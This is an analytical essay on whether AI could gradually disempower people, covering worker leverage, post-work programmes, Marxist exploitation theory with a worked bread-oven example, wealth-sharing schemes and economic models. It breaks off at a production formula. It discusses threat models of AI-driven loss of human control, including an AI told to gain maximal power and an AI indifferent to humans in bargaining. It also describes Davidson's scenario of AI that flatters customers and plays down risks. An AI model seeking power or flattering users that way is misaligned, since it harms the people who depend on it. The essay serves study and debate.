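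Defenders of the premise also use a thought experiment. Two teams of humans and AI compete, and only the team with more power at the end of the week survives. The people on one team tell their AI to gain as much power as it can, while the people on the other tell theirs to do the same but keep them in charge. The first team wins, so neither group of people ends up in charge. The example assumes that keeping people in charge puts a team at a large disadvantage and that the losing team does not survive. These assumptions fit a war better than most markets, where several companies can survive even if they are run differently.

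Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, regards the scenario as largely technologically deterministic. Nearly every feedback loop in it speeds up the loss of human leverage. Jedlička expects the spread of AI to differ between countries, because the European Union has stronger protections for workers and the Chinese Communist Party can control deployment more tightly. Such differences could protect some people for a time, but whether they would last depends on how much a country loses by using AI more slowly than its rivals.

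### Whether institutions serve people because they need them

Rulers can need people and still treat them badly. Feudal lords did this to their peasants, and Mowshowitz, who accepts the conclusion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, notes that dictators have abused populations they depended on. Dependence mainly limits how far the abuse can go, because rulers have to keep people alive and able to work and fight. Institutions also serve people they don't need. Democracies pay pensions to many people who will never work again, though younger workers supply much of the money and expect pensions of their own.

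Davidson thinks law and property could protect people once the economy no longer depends on their labor. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than 50 percent and give the money to people. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, similarly holds that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. On this view, most people might lose power to other people rather than to AIs.

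Kulveit has answered that property and taxes work only while the state enforces them, so people would depend on the state more than they do now, when someone who loses their savings can still earn a wage. Kulveit also argues that formal power can outlast real power. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has very little say in how it is spent. Critics point out that English kings lost much of their power through civil war, an execution and the overthrow of another king. The example shows that a ruler can keep a title after losing the power that came with it, but it is poor evidence that this happens without anyone noticing or fighting back.

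Mohseni puts the premise into a bargaining model in which humans and an AI divide a fixed amount of resources. An AI that doesn't care about people gives them a share only in return for what they supply. For illustration, suppose people need 20 percent of the resources to live as well as they did before AI. If the AI could produce 70 percent as much without people as with them, it would give up at most 30 percent of the resources for their help, so a deal could benefit both sides. If it could produce 90 percent as much alone, it would give up at most 10 percent, and people would end up worse off than before AI existed. The AI's capability affects this calculation only to the extent that it raises the share of output the AI could produce without people.

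People also have leverage if they can do damage when bargaining fails. In this example, if the AI needs nothing from them, they can keep their old standard of living only if they are able to destroy more than 20 percent of what it could produce. Even when a good deal is possible, they may not get it, because bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed. Without enough leverage of either kind, people can stay as well off as before only if the AI gives enough weight to their welfare, which is how the model defines alignment.

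Mohseni assumes rather than proves that both kinds of leverage shrink as AI improves. If new tasks for humans keep appearing, AI may continue to depend on humans. The model is therefore best read as an account of what follows if the first premise is true. Most of the model treats humanity as one party, but Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the other party is whoever controls it. The bargain is then between owners and everyone else, as in Marx, except that the owners may not need anyone's labor.

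### Whether people could undo the loss

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates two conditions for permanent disempowerment. People must lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. The first three premises support only the first condition.

Davidson thinks people could respond as the problems emerge, because a gradual loss of power would give them more time to understand it than a coup would. If engineers succeed in making AI that is truthful and does what its users want, presidents and company heads could also ask AI advisers where their decisions were leading, and would learn that they were about to lose power. For this reason, Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans by well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

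One reply is that people often fail to act on good advice. Governments have had detailed warnings about climate change for decades and still have not done enough. A citizen may also rely on one AI adviser while a ministry uses thousands of better ones. And an adviser can't give an unemployed worker anything to bargain with. Defenders of *Gradual Disempowerment* are unsure how much advisers would help. That depends on whether cooperation gets easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter at once, which nobody knows.

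Davidson also built the most plausible version of the opposing case and found it more convincing than expected. It doesn't require any AI to seek power. About twenty leading AI companies compete for customers in several rival blocs. Many customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down future risks. Others pay for truthful AI, but their warnings sound like an attack on everyone else's way of life. They are also less keen to start AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks.

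The argument about advisers is stronger for a few powerful people than for everyone else. A president who learns of a threat to the presidency can act on it, but millions of people without work might understand their position perfectly and still have to strike, vote or revolt to change it.

Drago and Laine give three reasons not to rely on revolt. A government that makes concessions under threat still has no economic reason to invest in people. It can withdraw the concessions once the threat has passed. With AI surveillance and cheap armed drones, it could also detect most opponents early and defeat an uprising. Drago and Laine conclude that democracy is probably necessary for escaping the problem, so they are more hopeful about countries that already have it.

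Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat conflict as marginal and assume that security forces equipped with AI would hold off a revolution. People have often resisted disruptive machines, from the Luddites who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers whose 2023 strike demanded limits on AI. Many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize. These cases make resistance likely, but they don't show that it would succeed. The writers could stop production because studios still needed their scripts, and Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived.

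Jedlička also discusses Marx, whose prediction of a conflict between workers and capitalists helped to create movements that changed the society he was describing. Forecasts of disempowerment might mobilize people in the same way and so help to prevent what they predict. The main AI texts make little use of the Marxist tradition. Laine's essay mentions strikes but appeals to Adam Smith, and Drago and Laine draw on research about oil states. Jedlička finds that Kulveit and colleagues engage too little with theories of conflict and collective action.

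If people's leverage is shrinking, they have reason to use it early. Mohseni cites an idea from research on war that a side growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, so the weakening side may do better to act while it can. Laine likewise urges people to secure the state's goodwill while they still have leverage. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes a tax on AI use and argues that governments should pass it before they lose their incentive to do so. Later governments would still have to collect the tax and spend it on their citizens.

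## Full automation as liberation or as loss of power

Post-work writers see ending necessary wage labor as an achievable political goal, and several of them want full automation for that reason. Other writers on the left expect full automation to leave most people at the mercy of whoever owns the machines. Automation alone doesn't give people free time, because owners can keep the savings as profit. The optimists therefore need a way to make owners share the gains, and it has to work even when owners no longer need workers.

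### From machine output to free time

The French social philosopher André Gorz argued from 1980 that automation had made full employment impossible to restore. *Crisis and Utopia* (Granter and Aroles, 2023) reports that he thought society could either live with mass unemployment or manage the decline of work so that everyone gained free time. He did not expect technology to determine which of these happened.

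Gorz set out a detailed plan in *The Right to an Income and the Right to Work*, part of a 1989 book. The normal working year would fall in stages from 1,600 hours to 1,000 over 15 to 20 years, with no loss of pay. People could work their 1,000 hours as two days a week or six months a year, or spread 5,000 hours over five years however they liked. Their pay would arrive year-round in two checks, the second from a social fund that recorded everyone's hours. Anyone who fell far behind would get one or two warning letters and then lose the second check.

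Gorz tied income to work on purpose. If the state simply pays people who have no job, he argued, those who do have one will always suspect them of idleness, and the recipients stay "at the mercy of a taxpayers' revolt". Gorz also raised the fear that a guaranteed minimum would work like opium, keeping a third of the population idle and silent while the rest enjoyed the country's wealth. People who owe society some work can demand a job and a full income in return. The plan also suited unions, which already bargained for paid holidays and parental leave. (In the last decade of his life Gorz nevertheless came to support an unconditional income.)

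In *The Problems with Work* (2014), the American political theorist Kathi Weeks argues for a shorter working week and a basic income without appealing to automation. She objects that jobs take up too much of people's lives, that there are too few of them, and that people who care for their families are not paid for it. She wants a thirty-hour week with no cut in pay, and a regular payment to everyone. The basic income would also strengthen workers' bargaining position. In Silver's terms, it would raise their marketplace power, because they could afford to refuse a bad job.

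*Inventing the Future* (2015), by Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, makes four demands, starting with full automation. Srnicek (2017) lists the others in *Towards a Post-Work World* as a three-day weekend, a universal basic income and "an ethic of play" in place of the work ethic. Danaher (2015) explains in *Demanding a Post-Work World* that Srnicek and Williams want the labor movement to welcome technological unemployment as an escape from drudgery. They hope to achieve this through a long campaign to change what most people regard as common sense, which a review in *International Socialism* calls a counter-hegemonic project. A reviewer for the Citizen's Income Trust, which is sympathetic to basic income, finds the chapter on building power disappointing and recommends founding many think tanks, as the free-market right did.

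The demands could reinforce one another. Srnicek (2018), in *Technology, capitalism, and the future of the left*, calls basic income a powerful tool for the working class. If people with a basic income turn down the worst jobs, employers have to raise wages or buy machines, and the machines reduce the work left to do. But the machines also reduce employers' need for workers. The program depends on a scarcity of willing workers, which full automation would end.

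Aaron Bastani, a British journalist, relies more on elections. In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), he predicts an "extreme supply" of information, labor, energy and raw materials. He told the *Guardian*, in an interview reported by Truthdig, that the political demand would be common ownership of everything that has been automated and a working week of 10 or 12 hours. According to Levy's *Getting lost on road to communist utopia* (2020), Bastani argues that most people have no time for politics except around elections, so a populist movement should win office and take much of the economy into public ownership. The government would then provide free universal basic services, such as housing and transport. It would also buy from local suppliers and set up regional public banks, which would lend to worker-owned businesses, according to Quillette's review *Fully Automated Luxury Communism*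 (2019).

Levy notes that the left wing of social democracy already shares many of these policies, but he cannot see how they would lead to communism or who would push them that far. He points out that mass movements, not elections, brought down the Soviet bloc regimes in 1989-91 and began the Arab Spring in 2011. According to a review in *Theory, Culture & Society*, the book also lacks a theory of power or class struggle. James Steinhoff and Atle Mikkola Kjøsen, introducing a 2021 issue of the journal *New Proposals*, extend the complaint to Srnicek and Williams. They argue that these writers have dropped the conflict between capital and labor and so do not address how capitalism would end.

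The charge fits Bastani best. Gorz did start from union bargaining, but he doubted that the traditional working class would lead the change. He looked instead to people in temporary and part-time jobs, who had little reason to identify with their work. Granter and Aroles find that such workers have lately become more militant, but mostly to get secure and dignified jobs. Baristas at Starbucks and staff at the crowdfunding company Kickstarter have fought to unionize. They have turned to the kind of organization that Gorz thought they would leave behind, one that depends on employers needing their labor.

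### Abundance without full automation

The economic historian Aaron Benanav argues in *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020) that abundance depends on institutions rather than full automation. He thinks people could have most of what the post-work writers promise with roughly existing technology if they shared out the remaining necessary work and guaranteed everyone the means to live. He also doubts that full automation is close because, as Granter and Aroles summarize his argument, displaced workers push down wages in other industries, so machines are not worth buying there. Liu gives a similar reason.

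Some historical evidence supports the point about institutions. Levy notes that the world had the technical means to feed everyone in the twentieth century, yet people starved. The economist Amartya Sen showed that famines happened because food was in the wrong place and controlled by the wrong people. Levy also scorns Bastani's hopes for asteroid mining. Bastani cites an estimate that the iron in one asteroid, 16 Psyche, is worth $10,000 quadrillion. Lindy Elkins-Tanton, the scientist who produced the estimate, said she had calculated it for fun and that there was no way to bring the iron to Earth.

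The advantage of Benanav's version, as of Gorz's, is that people still do some necessary work and can withhold it to defend the institutions that guarantee their living. The disadvantage is that they have to establish those institutions over the opposition of owners who would lose by them, and cheap AI labor would make the owners harder to pressure.

### When the rich no longer need the poor

Gorz also warned that if work was not shared out, people without secure jobs would compete desperately to sell domestic services to a well-paid minority. Granter and Aroles see today's food-delivery riders as an early form of this new servant class. Servants still have employers, but the writer Peter Frase considers what might happen to people whom nobody wants to employ.

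Frase (2011), in *Four Futures*, an essay for the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, assumes that machines do all the work and asks whether resources in the resulting society are abundant or scarce, and whether people are equal or ruled by an elite. Abundance with equality gives communism. Scarcity with equality gives a form of socialism that plans consumption instead of labor. Abundance under an elite gives what Frase calls rentism, in which the owners of patents and copyrights charge a fee for everything the machines make. Scarcity under an elite leads to "exterminism".

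Rentism has a problem of realization, because people without jobs can't pay the fees. The owners as a group would gain from a tax that gave their customers money to spend, but each would prefer that the others pay it, so they all have a reason to resist. Even a universal income that served the owners' interests would therefore need a state strong enough to tax them.

Frase's account of exterminism, like the Marxist claim, starts from the mutual need between capitalists and workers. Once robots end the capitalists' need for workers, the rich face a large, poor population that might one day seize their property. They could buy off the poor with welfare payments, but Frase expects the poor to keep asking for more, as he thinks they did at the height of the welfare state. The rich could also retreat behind walls, but the walls might fail. Their remaining option is to kill the poor. The 2016 book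 that grew out of the essay, as quoted in a review by Szetela, describes the poor as "merely a danger and an inconvenience" once the rulers no longer exploit them.

Frase offers this as an extreme case, not a forecast, and one step in his argument is doubtful. Demands rose under the welfare state partly because unemployment was low and workers could strike. People living on payments from the rich would have neither advantage, so buying them off might be cheaper and more stable than Frase thinks. They could still riot, and in Mohseni's bargaining model the ability to do damage is a form of leverage. But in Frase's scenario that ability is also the rulers' motive for attacking, so it would be dangerous for people to rely on threats alone once their work is no longer needed.

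In exterminism, the rich at least remain in charge. *Inhuman Power* (Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff, 2019) goes further and describes AI as "the power of autonomous capital". The phrase "inhuman power" comes from the young Marx, who used it for a system that workers had made and that ruled over them. AI would complete this process, with the market operating beyond human control.

Khreiche (2020) summarizes the argument in a book review. AI becomes infrastructure for every business, as electricity did, and a few large companies control it. For now, these companies need vast amounts of data from ordinary people and workers to clean it, but they aim for a level of automation that would give capital "unprecedented independence from labour". The data cleaners and the engineers may both be building their own replacements. If AGI arrived, humanity could become "outdated hardware" for capitalism.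 Dyer-Witheford and colleagues criticize writers who stress how much hidden human labor AI still uses, because this plays down what AI may be able to do. They also criticize Srnicek, Williams and Bastani for assuming that people can easily detach the technology from capitalism and use it for other ends.

*Inhuman Power* came out more than five years before *Gradual Disempowerment*, and their arguments overlap a good deal. In both, people lose control to an economic system that no longer needs them, even if no AI rebels. Some Marxists had therefore already reached this broader claim from their own theory. Other Marxists reject it. In *Why Machines Don't Create Value* (2021), a writer in the Marxist magazine Cosmonaut argues that only human labor produces surplus value, however clever the machines, and calls the contrary view reactionary.

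The two works differ most in their remedies. The publisher's summary of *Inhuman Power* presents communist revolution as the only way to avoid human obsolescence. Khreiche adds that Dyer-Witheford and colleagues consider basic income and green planning inadequate, and see more promise in movements that want to slow economic growth. However, a revolution needs people who can bring production or the state to a halt, and workers have already lost their strongest leverage if capital no longer depends on their labor.

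### What would enforce the settlement

Suppose workers win a thirty-hour week, then a twenty-hour week, and a basic income funded by taxes on the machines, because employers and the government need them. Some years later, the machines can do everything, and a new government wants to cut the payments. Workers would once have gone on strike, but now a strike would cause no losses. Anyone proposing a post-work program that ends in full automation has to explain what would protect the settlement at that point.

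In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) sort the main proposals for sharing wealth by how much control they give people over the capital that produces it. They add philanthropy and "kill switches" as the two extremes of the scale.

| Proposal | What people receive | What control they have |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | None |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the state | Votes for the politicians who tax and regulate companies |
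| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from capital that the state owns | The same votes, and the state's power as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own, perhaps with limits on selling | Shareholders' votes and dividends, without the state in between |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Machines or buildings of their own | The ability to redirect, shut down or destroy them |

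Basic income is the least protective of the serious proposals. Weeks is right that it would help workers bargain, but it would do so only while they have work to withhold. But Trammell and Ho think it may be too fatalistic to expect the payments to stop. Nearly every rich country supports large numbers of old, disabled and destitute people whose labor employers don't value highly. Rich citizens pay their taxes partly because other rich citizens' taxes fund a legal system that punishes evasion. This arrangement could in principle continue when nobody works, though it would then depend on cooperation among the wealthy, who might renegotiate it.

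The comparison with pensioners is encouraging but imperfect, because today's taxpayers expect to receive pensions themselves. If most adults lived on transfers, the taxpayers would be a small group of owners who never expected to need transfers.

With a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by the state, a government would not have to persuade the owners to pay each year, and dividends would keep coming if a company moved abroad. The best-known example is Alaska's oil-funded dividend, which residents have received every year since 1982. When oil revenue collapsed, the governor vetoed about half of the 2016 payment, and in 2017 the state supreme court ruled that the dividend had to go through the annual budget like other spending. The dividend survived, but residents could not enforce the amount they had come to expect. This was at best an easy test, because Alaska was a democracy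 where most adults still had jobs.

Bastani's proposal for public ownership has a similar weakness. It transfers control of capital from private owners to the government. A government that owned the machines would have no need to tax its citizens' wages, the condition Drago and Laine fear. Citizens would need strong democratic control over the state before the transfer, because the transfer would not create it.

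Universal basic capital would give people property that the government would have to confiscate openly, instead of a payment it could trim in a budget. People could in theory buy shares with a basic income, but Trammell and Ho give reasons for the state to provide shares directly. Many people are used to living on wages and trusting the state, and might save too little. Widespread ownership also protects everyone from a few very rich people with private armies of drones, and the state may be able to invest more cheaply than millions of individuals can. Small shareholders would still depend on courts to uphold their claims, and they would need something like a union to act together and outvote large shareholders.

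Kill switches come closest to replacing the strike. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea sounds cartoonish and that putting destruction devices in critical infrastructure would be immensely risky. Strikes were effective partly because workers cannot be separated from their labor-power, so an employer has to secure their cooperation again every day. But someone else can buy, steal or disconnect a switch, and the owners could build new machines without one.

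None of these arrangements is self-enforcing, so Trammell and Ho, like Laine, urge people to act while they still have political options. Acting early would help most if it changed who owned the machines, since a transfer of property is harder to reverse than a promise of income. Even then, people would still need to be able to defend the new arrangement later.

Gorz's plan deals with this better than the programs for full automation do, although he designed it for another purpose. If everyone works 1,000 hours a year, everyone is still needed and can still strike. If better machines cut the hours to 500 or 200, workers' leverage would shrink but remain widely shared. It would last only while employers had a reason to use people for those hours instead of machines. With no necessary work left, the quota would be make-work, and the second check would be the kind of transfer that Gorz thought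 a taxpayers' revolt could end.

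## Exploited or unneeded: tests from class theory

People who lived on such a transfer would do no work for the owners of the machines, so the owners would not be exploiting them in the Marxist sense. The recipients might still be worse off than exploited workers. Most Marxists have given up the labor theory of value, on which Marx based his account of exploitation, and several theorists have tried to define exploitation without it. Their definitions help settle whether an underpaid worker and a person no employer needs have the same kind of problem.

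### Oppression without exploitation

Wright (2015), in *Understanding Class*, sets three conditions for exploitation:

1. The exploiters are better off because the exploited are worse off.
2. This happens because the exploited lack access to productive resources, such as land or machines.
3. The exploiters gain by taking the fruits of the exploited people's work.

A group can also gain by keeping others away from resources even when it has no use for their labor. Wright calls this nonexploitative economic oppression, and his main example is the treatment of indigenous people by European settlers. Settlers took the land in both North America and Southern Africa. In Southern Africa they then put the indigenous population to work on farms and later in mines, but in North America they generally did not want Native Americans' labor. Wright argues that settlers in North America could therefore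 respond to conflict with genocide. Americans had a saying that the only good Indian was a dead one, but there is no such saying about slaves or workers, because the people who profit from their labor need them alive.

Wright also considers unions that raise the wages of low-paid workers and so leave some people without jobs. He tests whether the employed workers exploit the unemployed by asking what would happen if the unemployed emigrated. The workers would face less competition and would probably be better off, so they can't be exploiting the unemployed, though they may be oppressing them by keeping them out of work. The Lancashire unions evidently reasoned the same way when they paid surplus spinners to emigrate.

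Wright adds that employers who need workers have to pay for supervision, and often pay higher wages than they otherwise would to make workers afraid of losing their jobs. Machines that worked as instructed would spare employers both costs.

The sociologist Aage Sørensen, whose theory Wright was criticizing, thought the condition that exploiters take other people's work added nothing, since settlers and Native Americans had opposed interests without it. Sørensen defined exploitation as an advantage from owning something that earns more than it would under perfect competition. By that definition, a company with a monopoly on the best AI could exploit people who had never worked for it, and the Marxist claim and the AI claim would describe the same kind of relation. Wright replied that the stronger side can do far worse things to people it doesn't need without hurting itself. That difference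 is central to worker power, so Wright's definition is more useful here.

His historical comparison is only suggestive, because the colonies differed in much besides their need for labor, such as the number of settlers. Being needed for labor does not always protect people, either. In German South West Africa, now Namibia, the army killed most of the Herero between 1904 and 1908, although the governor had objected that the colony needed them as laborers.

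### Roemer's test, with numbers

The economist John Roemer defines exploitation by imagining that a group leaves the economy. Roemer (1986), in *Analytical Marxism*, borrows the idea from game theory, in which a group can reject a distribution of income if its members could do better on their own. The result depends on what they may take with them. Roemer (1992), in *Second Thoughts on Property Relations and Exploitation*, restates the conditions under which capitalists exploit workers. Applied to owners and everyone else, they are:

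1. The non-owners would be better off if they left with an equal share per person of society's transferable property, such as land and machines.
2. The owners would be worse off if they left with their own equal share.
3. The owners would be worse off if the non-owners left with only what they have now.

In a simple example, ten people live on bread, and two of them own all ten ovens. A person can make ten loaves a day with an oven but only two without one, and nobody can work more than one oven. The owners work one oven each and hire the other eight people to work the rest for six loaves a day each. The ovens produce 100 loaves a day, of which the workers take home 48 and each owner keeps 26.

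Now suppose the ovens run by themselves and still produce 100 loaves. The owners have no reason to hire anyone, but they give the other eight people a basic income of three loaves each and keep 38 apiece.

| Loaves per person per day | Factory economy | Fully automated economy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-owners now | 6 | 3 |
| Non-owners, if they left with eight ovens | 10 | 10 |
| Owners now | 26 | 38 |
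| Owners, if they left with two ovens | 10 | 10 |
| Owners, if the others left with nothing | 10 | 50 |

The factory owners exploit their workers by Roemer's definition, because they would drop from 26 loaves to 10 if the workers walked out. A strike would hurt them for the same reason. The owners of the automatic ovens are not exploiting anybody, because they would gain twelve loaves each if everyone else disappeared. But the other eight have a stronger complaint than before, because an equal share of the ovens would now bring them seven extra loaves a day, compared with four before.

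Owners could stop needing most people well before full automation. If one person could work five ovens, the two owners could run all ten ovens themselves. If they preferred not to work, they would need to hire only two of the other eight people, and the remaining six would have nothing to bargain with. This assumes that the number of ovens is fixed. If the owners kept building ovens, they might hire the six again. Marx expected growing investment to draw workers back in this way.

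Roemer tests for feudal exploitation with a different rule, under which a group leaves with what it already owns. Serfs would have gained from leaving on these terms, because they would have kept their family plots and stopped working for the lord. In the automated bread economy, the owners would gain, going from 38 loaves to 50, while the others would fall from three loaves to two. By the feudal rule, the people on basic income therefore exploit the owners. Roemer noticed a similar problem with children, the old and the disabled, whom most versions of his test would count as exploiters of the people who support them. He considered requiring that exploiters also dominate the exploited, but thought this fix was ad hoc. Sørensen accepted such results and counted welfare recipients as an exploiting class, although he thought a decent society needed to support them. Wealthy taxpayers in an automated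 economy could use the same reasoning to claim that they are exploited.

Roemer came to believe that the real injustice lies in who owns what, and that exploitation is only an imperfect sign of it. In one of his examples, Andrea has a big machine and Bob a small one. Bob could live by working his own machine, but he earns the same living in fewer hours by working Andrea's, and she lives on the profits. Roemer counts this as exploitation only because he assumes the machines were unjustly distributed to begin with. If Andrea's machine ran itself, she would not hire Bob, and he would go back to working longer hours on the small one. The exploitation would end, but Bob would be worse off and the ownership would be just as unjust. Wright, paraphrasing the economist Joan Robinson, similarly says that the only thing worse than being exploited by capitalists is not being exploited by them.

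Neither Wright nor Roemer accounts for the version of the AI claim in which owners also lose control of production. The automatic ovens would keep baking if the two owners left too, but the owners' departure would benefit or harm someone only if AI systems can be better or worse off. If they can't, people have lost control of production, but no exploiting or oppressing class remains.

### Four features that used to go together

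In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), the philosopher G. A. Cohen, from the same group of Marxists as Roemer, wrote that earlier socialists had believed workers were the majority of society, produced its wealth, were the people capitalists exploited, and were the people in need. Those socialists concluded that workers had nothing to lose from a revolution and could carry one out. Cohen argued that these four features no longer belonged to a single group. Many people who produce wealth in rich countries are not poor, and many of the poorest people have no job, so nobody is exploiting their labor.

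Full automation would remove two of the features, since most people would no longer produce anything the economy needed and owners would no longer exploit them. They would still be the majority, and they would be in need unless they received a large transfer of income or property. Cohen's revolutionary class would still have the numbers and the motive for revolution, but it could no longer stop production.

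It would also have lost an argument available to poor workers, who could say both that they had made the wealth and that they needed it. In one version, which Cohen called the plain Marxian argument, the laborer alone makes the product and the capitalist receives part of its value, so the capitalist exploits the laborer. This argument does not apply where there are no laborers. But Roemer reports that Cohen himself thought profit was exploitation only if it was wrong for capitalists to own the means of production while workers did not. People could still make that objection to the owners of automatic machines.

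People could also claim a share as past producers, because AI companies trained their models on what they had written and made. This may be a good moral or legal argument, but it gives people no structural power, since they can't withdraw work they have already done.

### Fear of AI as fear of capitalism

Many writers on the left think that the AI claim needs no separate theory. In 2021 the science fiction writer Ted Chiang told the journalist Ezra Klein that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". *Why We Fear AI* (Blix and Glimmer, 2025) quotes this remark and builds a theory on it. Blix and Glimmer point out that a chief executive who stops pursuing profit soon loses the job, and a company that stops pursuing it loses its market. Capitalism thus seems to have a will that belongs to nobody in particular. People find this hard to imagine and look for someone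 in charge. They also tend to assume that any text they read has a mind behind it, even when a language model produced it. Blix and Glimmer suspect that people combine these two tendencies and imagine an AI that wants what companies already want.

Blix and Glimmer's chief example is the story of an AI that turns the whole Earth into paper clips because making them is its only goal. They read it as a story about the endless pursuit of profit, told as if the danger came from the machine's intelligence. They add that people in different classes fear different things. An executive may feel that the drive for profit is their own, while a worker feels it as pressure from above.

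This may well explain why the story appeals to so many people, but it doesn't show that the story is wrong. A machine with a badly chosen goal could be dangerous even if people found the idea plausible only because of their experience at work. Blix and Glimmer's picture of executives who cannot choose otherwise is also close to the premise that competition forces firms to adopt AI. Kulveit and colleagues go further and ask what happens when the executives are replaceable too. The book's account of AI at work is more traditional. In a passage quoted in Working Library's *Why We Fear AI*, Blix and Glimmer say that companies use AI to automate supervision and to lower wages, for instance by enlarging the pool of people who can do a given task, and an employer who does this still needs workers. Villarreal (2025), writing from the left in *Pre-Digestion of the Status Quo*, grants that the book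 has merits but objects that it relies too heavily on familiar academic ideas to allow a broader discussion of AI.

Others on the left have denied that AI can do much. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* reports that *The Nation*, *The New Republic* and the literary magazine *n+1* have described language models as little more than word predictors. This view draws heavily on the linguist Emily Bender, who argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot in principle learn meaning. Because this is a claim of principle, no improvement in the models could refute it. It also matters little to worker power, because if a machine can do a translator's job, an employer can replace the translator whether or not the machine understands French.

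Some of these writers believe that bosses want to replace everyone with AI and also that AI can't do the work. These beliefs are consistent, because an employer can use even a poor machine to frighten staff. If both were true, the older class analysis would be enough. But the belief that AI can't do the work has held up poorly. In autumn 2025, *n+1* predicted that progress would stall, a few weeks before three much stronger models came out. A more durable objection is that AI may not replace many manual jobs for some time. When one writer claimed that AI was leaving unions too little to do, Damage Magazine replied that truck drivers and construction workers could still organize.

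Left-wing politicians have generally been more alarmed than left-wing intellectuals. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that Congress was hardly discussing AI, and Alex Bores, a member of the New York state assembly, said voters came to him worried about what AI could do. *Jacobin* published a cover story on extinction risk by the journalist Garrison Lovely in January 2024. By July 2025, *Jacobin*'s *AI-Driven Worker Displacement Is a Serious Threat* had warned of large job losses and called for egalitarian policies to deal with them.

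### Lovely's attempt to join the two

Lovely's book *Obsolete* (2026) combines the class analysis with AI safety concerns. In *Help me launch Obsolete* (2026), he describes AGI as a machine that "produces labor itself" instead of goods or services. Owners have always been able to replace some workers with machines, but they still needed people. AI companies are trying to end that need. Lovely calls this the "Obsoleting Project" and regards it as an "inequality engine" that turns capital into other people's unemployment. He criticizes safety researchers for concentrating on technical solutions and left-wing skeptics for dismissing the technology.

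Researchers usually understand alignment as the problem of making AI do what people want, and sometimes also of wanting the right things. Lovely adds an economic problem and a geopolitical one. Companies will align their systems only as far as it helps them compete, and fear of foreign rivals drives everyone to hurry. He concludes that solving the usual alignment problem would not be necessary, and that it would not be sufficient either, because a perfectly obedient AI could still put everyone out of work.

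In Wright's terms, Lovely describes an attempt by employers to move from exploiting people to not needing them. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?*, a review of the book, opens with a software engineer who is partway through that change. When a problem stumps the team, colleagues now ask why they don't give it to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which usually solves it within minutes. The engineer still has a job but has begun to feel interchangeable.

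Lovely's synthesis is less clear about who loses. He counts bosses, owners of capital and the nations that can afford to take part among the winners, yet he also says the project would make all of humanity obsolete. Both could happen if competition first enriched the owners and later pushed them to hand over control. But that second stage needs its own argument, such as the one Kulveit and colleagues make or the one in *Inhuman Power*.

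He wants to stop the project, and cites as a precedent the Nuclear Freeze movement, which he credits with turning President Reagan toward arms control. The Freeze campaign relied on public opinion and votes more than on strikes, so it drew on being the majority, the one source of strength in Cohen's list that automation does not weaken. The precedent is imperfect because Reagan also had a new Soviet leader who wanted an agreement, and no company stood to make trillions of dollars from a nuclear war.

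### The same argument without capitalists

If fear of AI were only fear of capitalism, public ownership should remove it. Chiang made the milder suggestion that people would worry much less about new technology if the whole world were run like Denmark. A defender of the disempowerment argument can reply that none of its premises is about private property, since AI could replace workers in a state factory as well as in a private one.

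Suppose a ministry takes over the ten automatic ovens and gives everyone ten loaves a day. Everyone except the two owners is much better off. But if two officials control the ministry, they could become as rich as the old owners by cutting the ration, and they would lose nothing if the other eight people left. The eight are safe only while they can remove the officials and get that decision enforced.

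Workers under public ownership have needed leverage before. In August 1980, workers at hundreds of enterprises joined strikers at the state-owned Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk, Poland, and within three weeks the government had agreed to allow independent unions. The workers won this right, which state ownership had not given them, because the government needed them back at work. The government suppressed their union, Solidarity, after declaring martial law in 1981, but resumed negotiations with it after a new wave of strikes in 1988. A government with automated shipyards and mines would have been under much less pressure to negotiate.

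A Marxist could answer that Polish workers never really owned the shipyard, because party officials controlled it. Class theory can explain this case, since Wright treated control over organizations as an asset that people can use to exploit others. But a Marxist who gives this answer must also accept that abolishing private ownership is not enough to end exploitation.

The premise about competition depends more on the economic system. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that AI is far more dangerous in an economy that pursues endless growth than in one that aims to provide enough for everyone within environmental limits. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who expects rich people to use AI to replace workers and blames "the capitalist system". They propose capping resource use and treating AI as a commons, a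 resource that people own and govern together. A single planned economy covering the whole world would have no rivals, so it could introduce AI slowly. Several planned economies could still race each other, as the Soviet Union raced the United States in nuclear weapons even though it had no private arms companies.

O'Neill and colleagues also want governments to favor AI tools that need a human operator over agents that act on their own. Of their proposals, this would do the most for worker power, because operators can strike. A capitalist country could adopt the rule as easily as a socialist one, but either would produce less than a rival that let the agents work alone.

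## Economic models of wages and bargaining when machines can do the work

Striking workers can win concessions only if their employer would lose money by replacing them. Economists use models of production to study how much employers depend on workers. In these models, pay reflects how well machines can do a worker's job. Models of advanced AI produce results ranging from wages that rise forever to wages that collapse within a few years, mainly because the modelers disagree about whether some work will always need a person.

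### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor measures how readily firms swap one for the other when prices change. Suppose wages rise by 10 percent compared with the cost of using machines. If firms respond by using 5 percent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 0.5. If they use 20 percent more, it is 2. Economists usually put this number into a production function, a formula for how much an economy can produce from given amounts of capital and labor. In a simplified form, the standard function with a constant elasticity is:

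Y = [a × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

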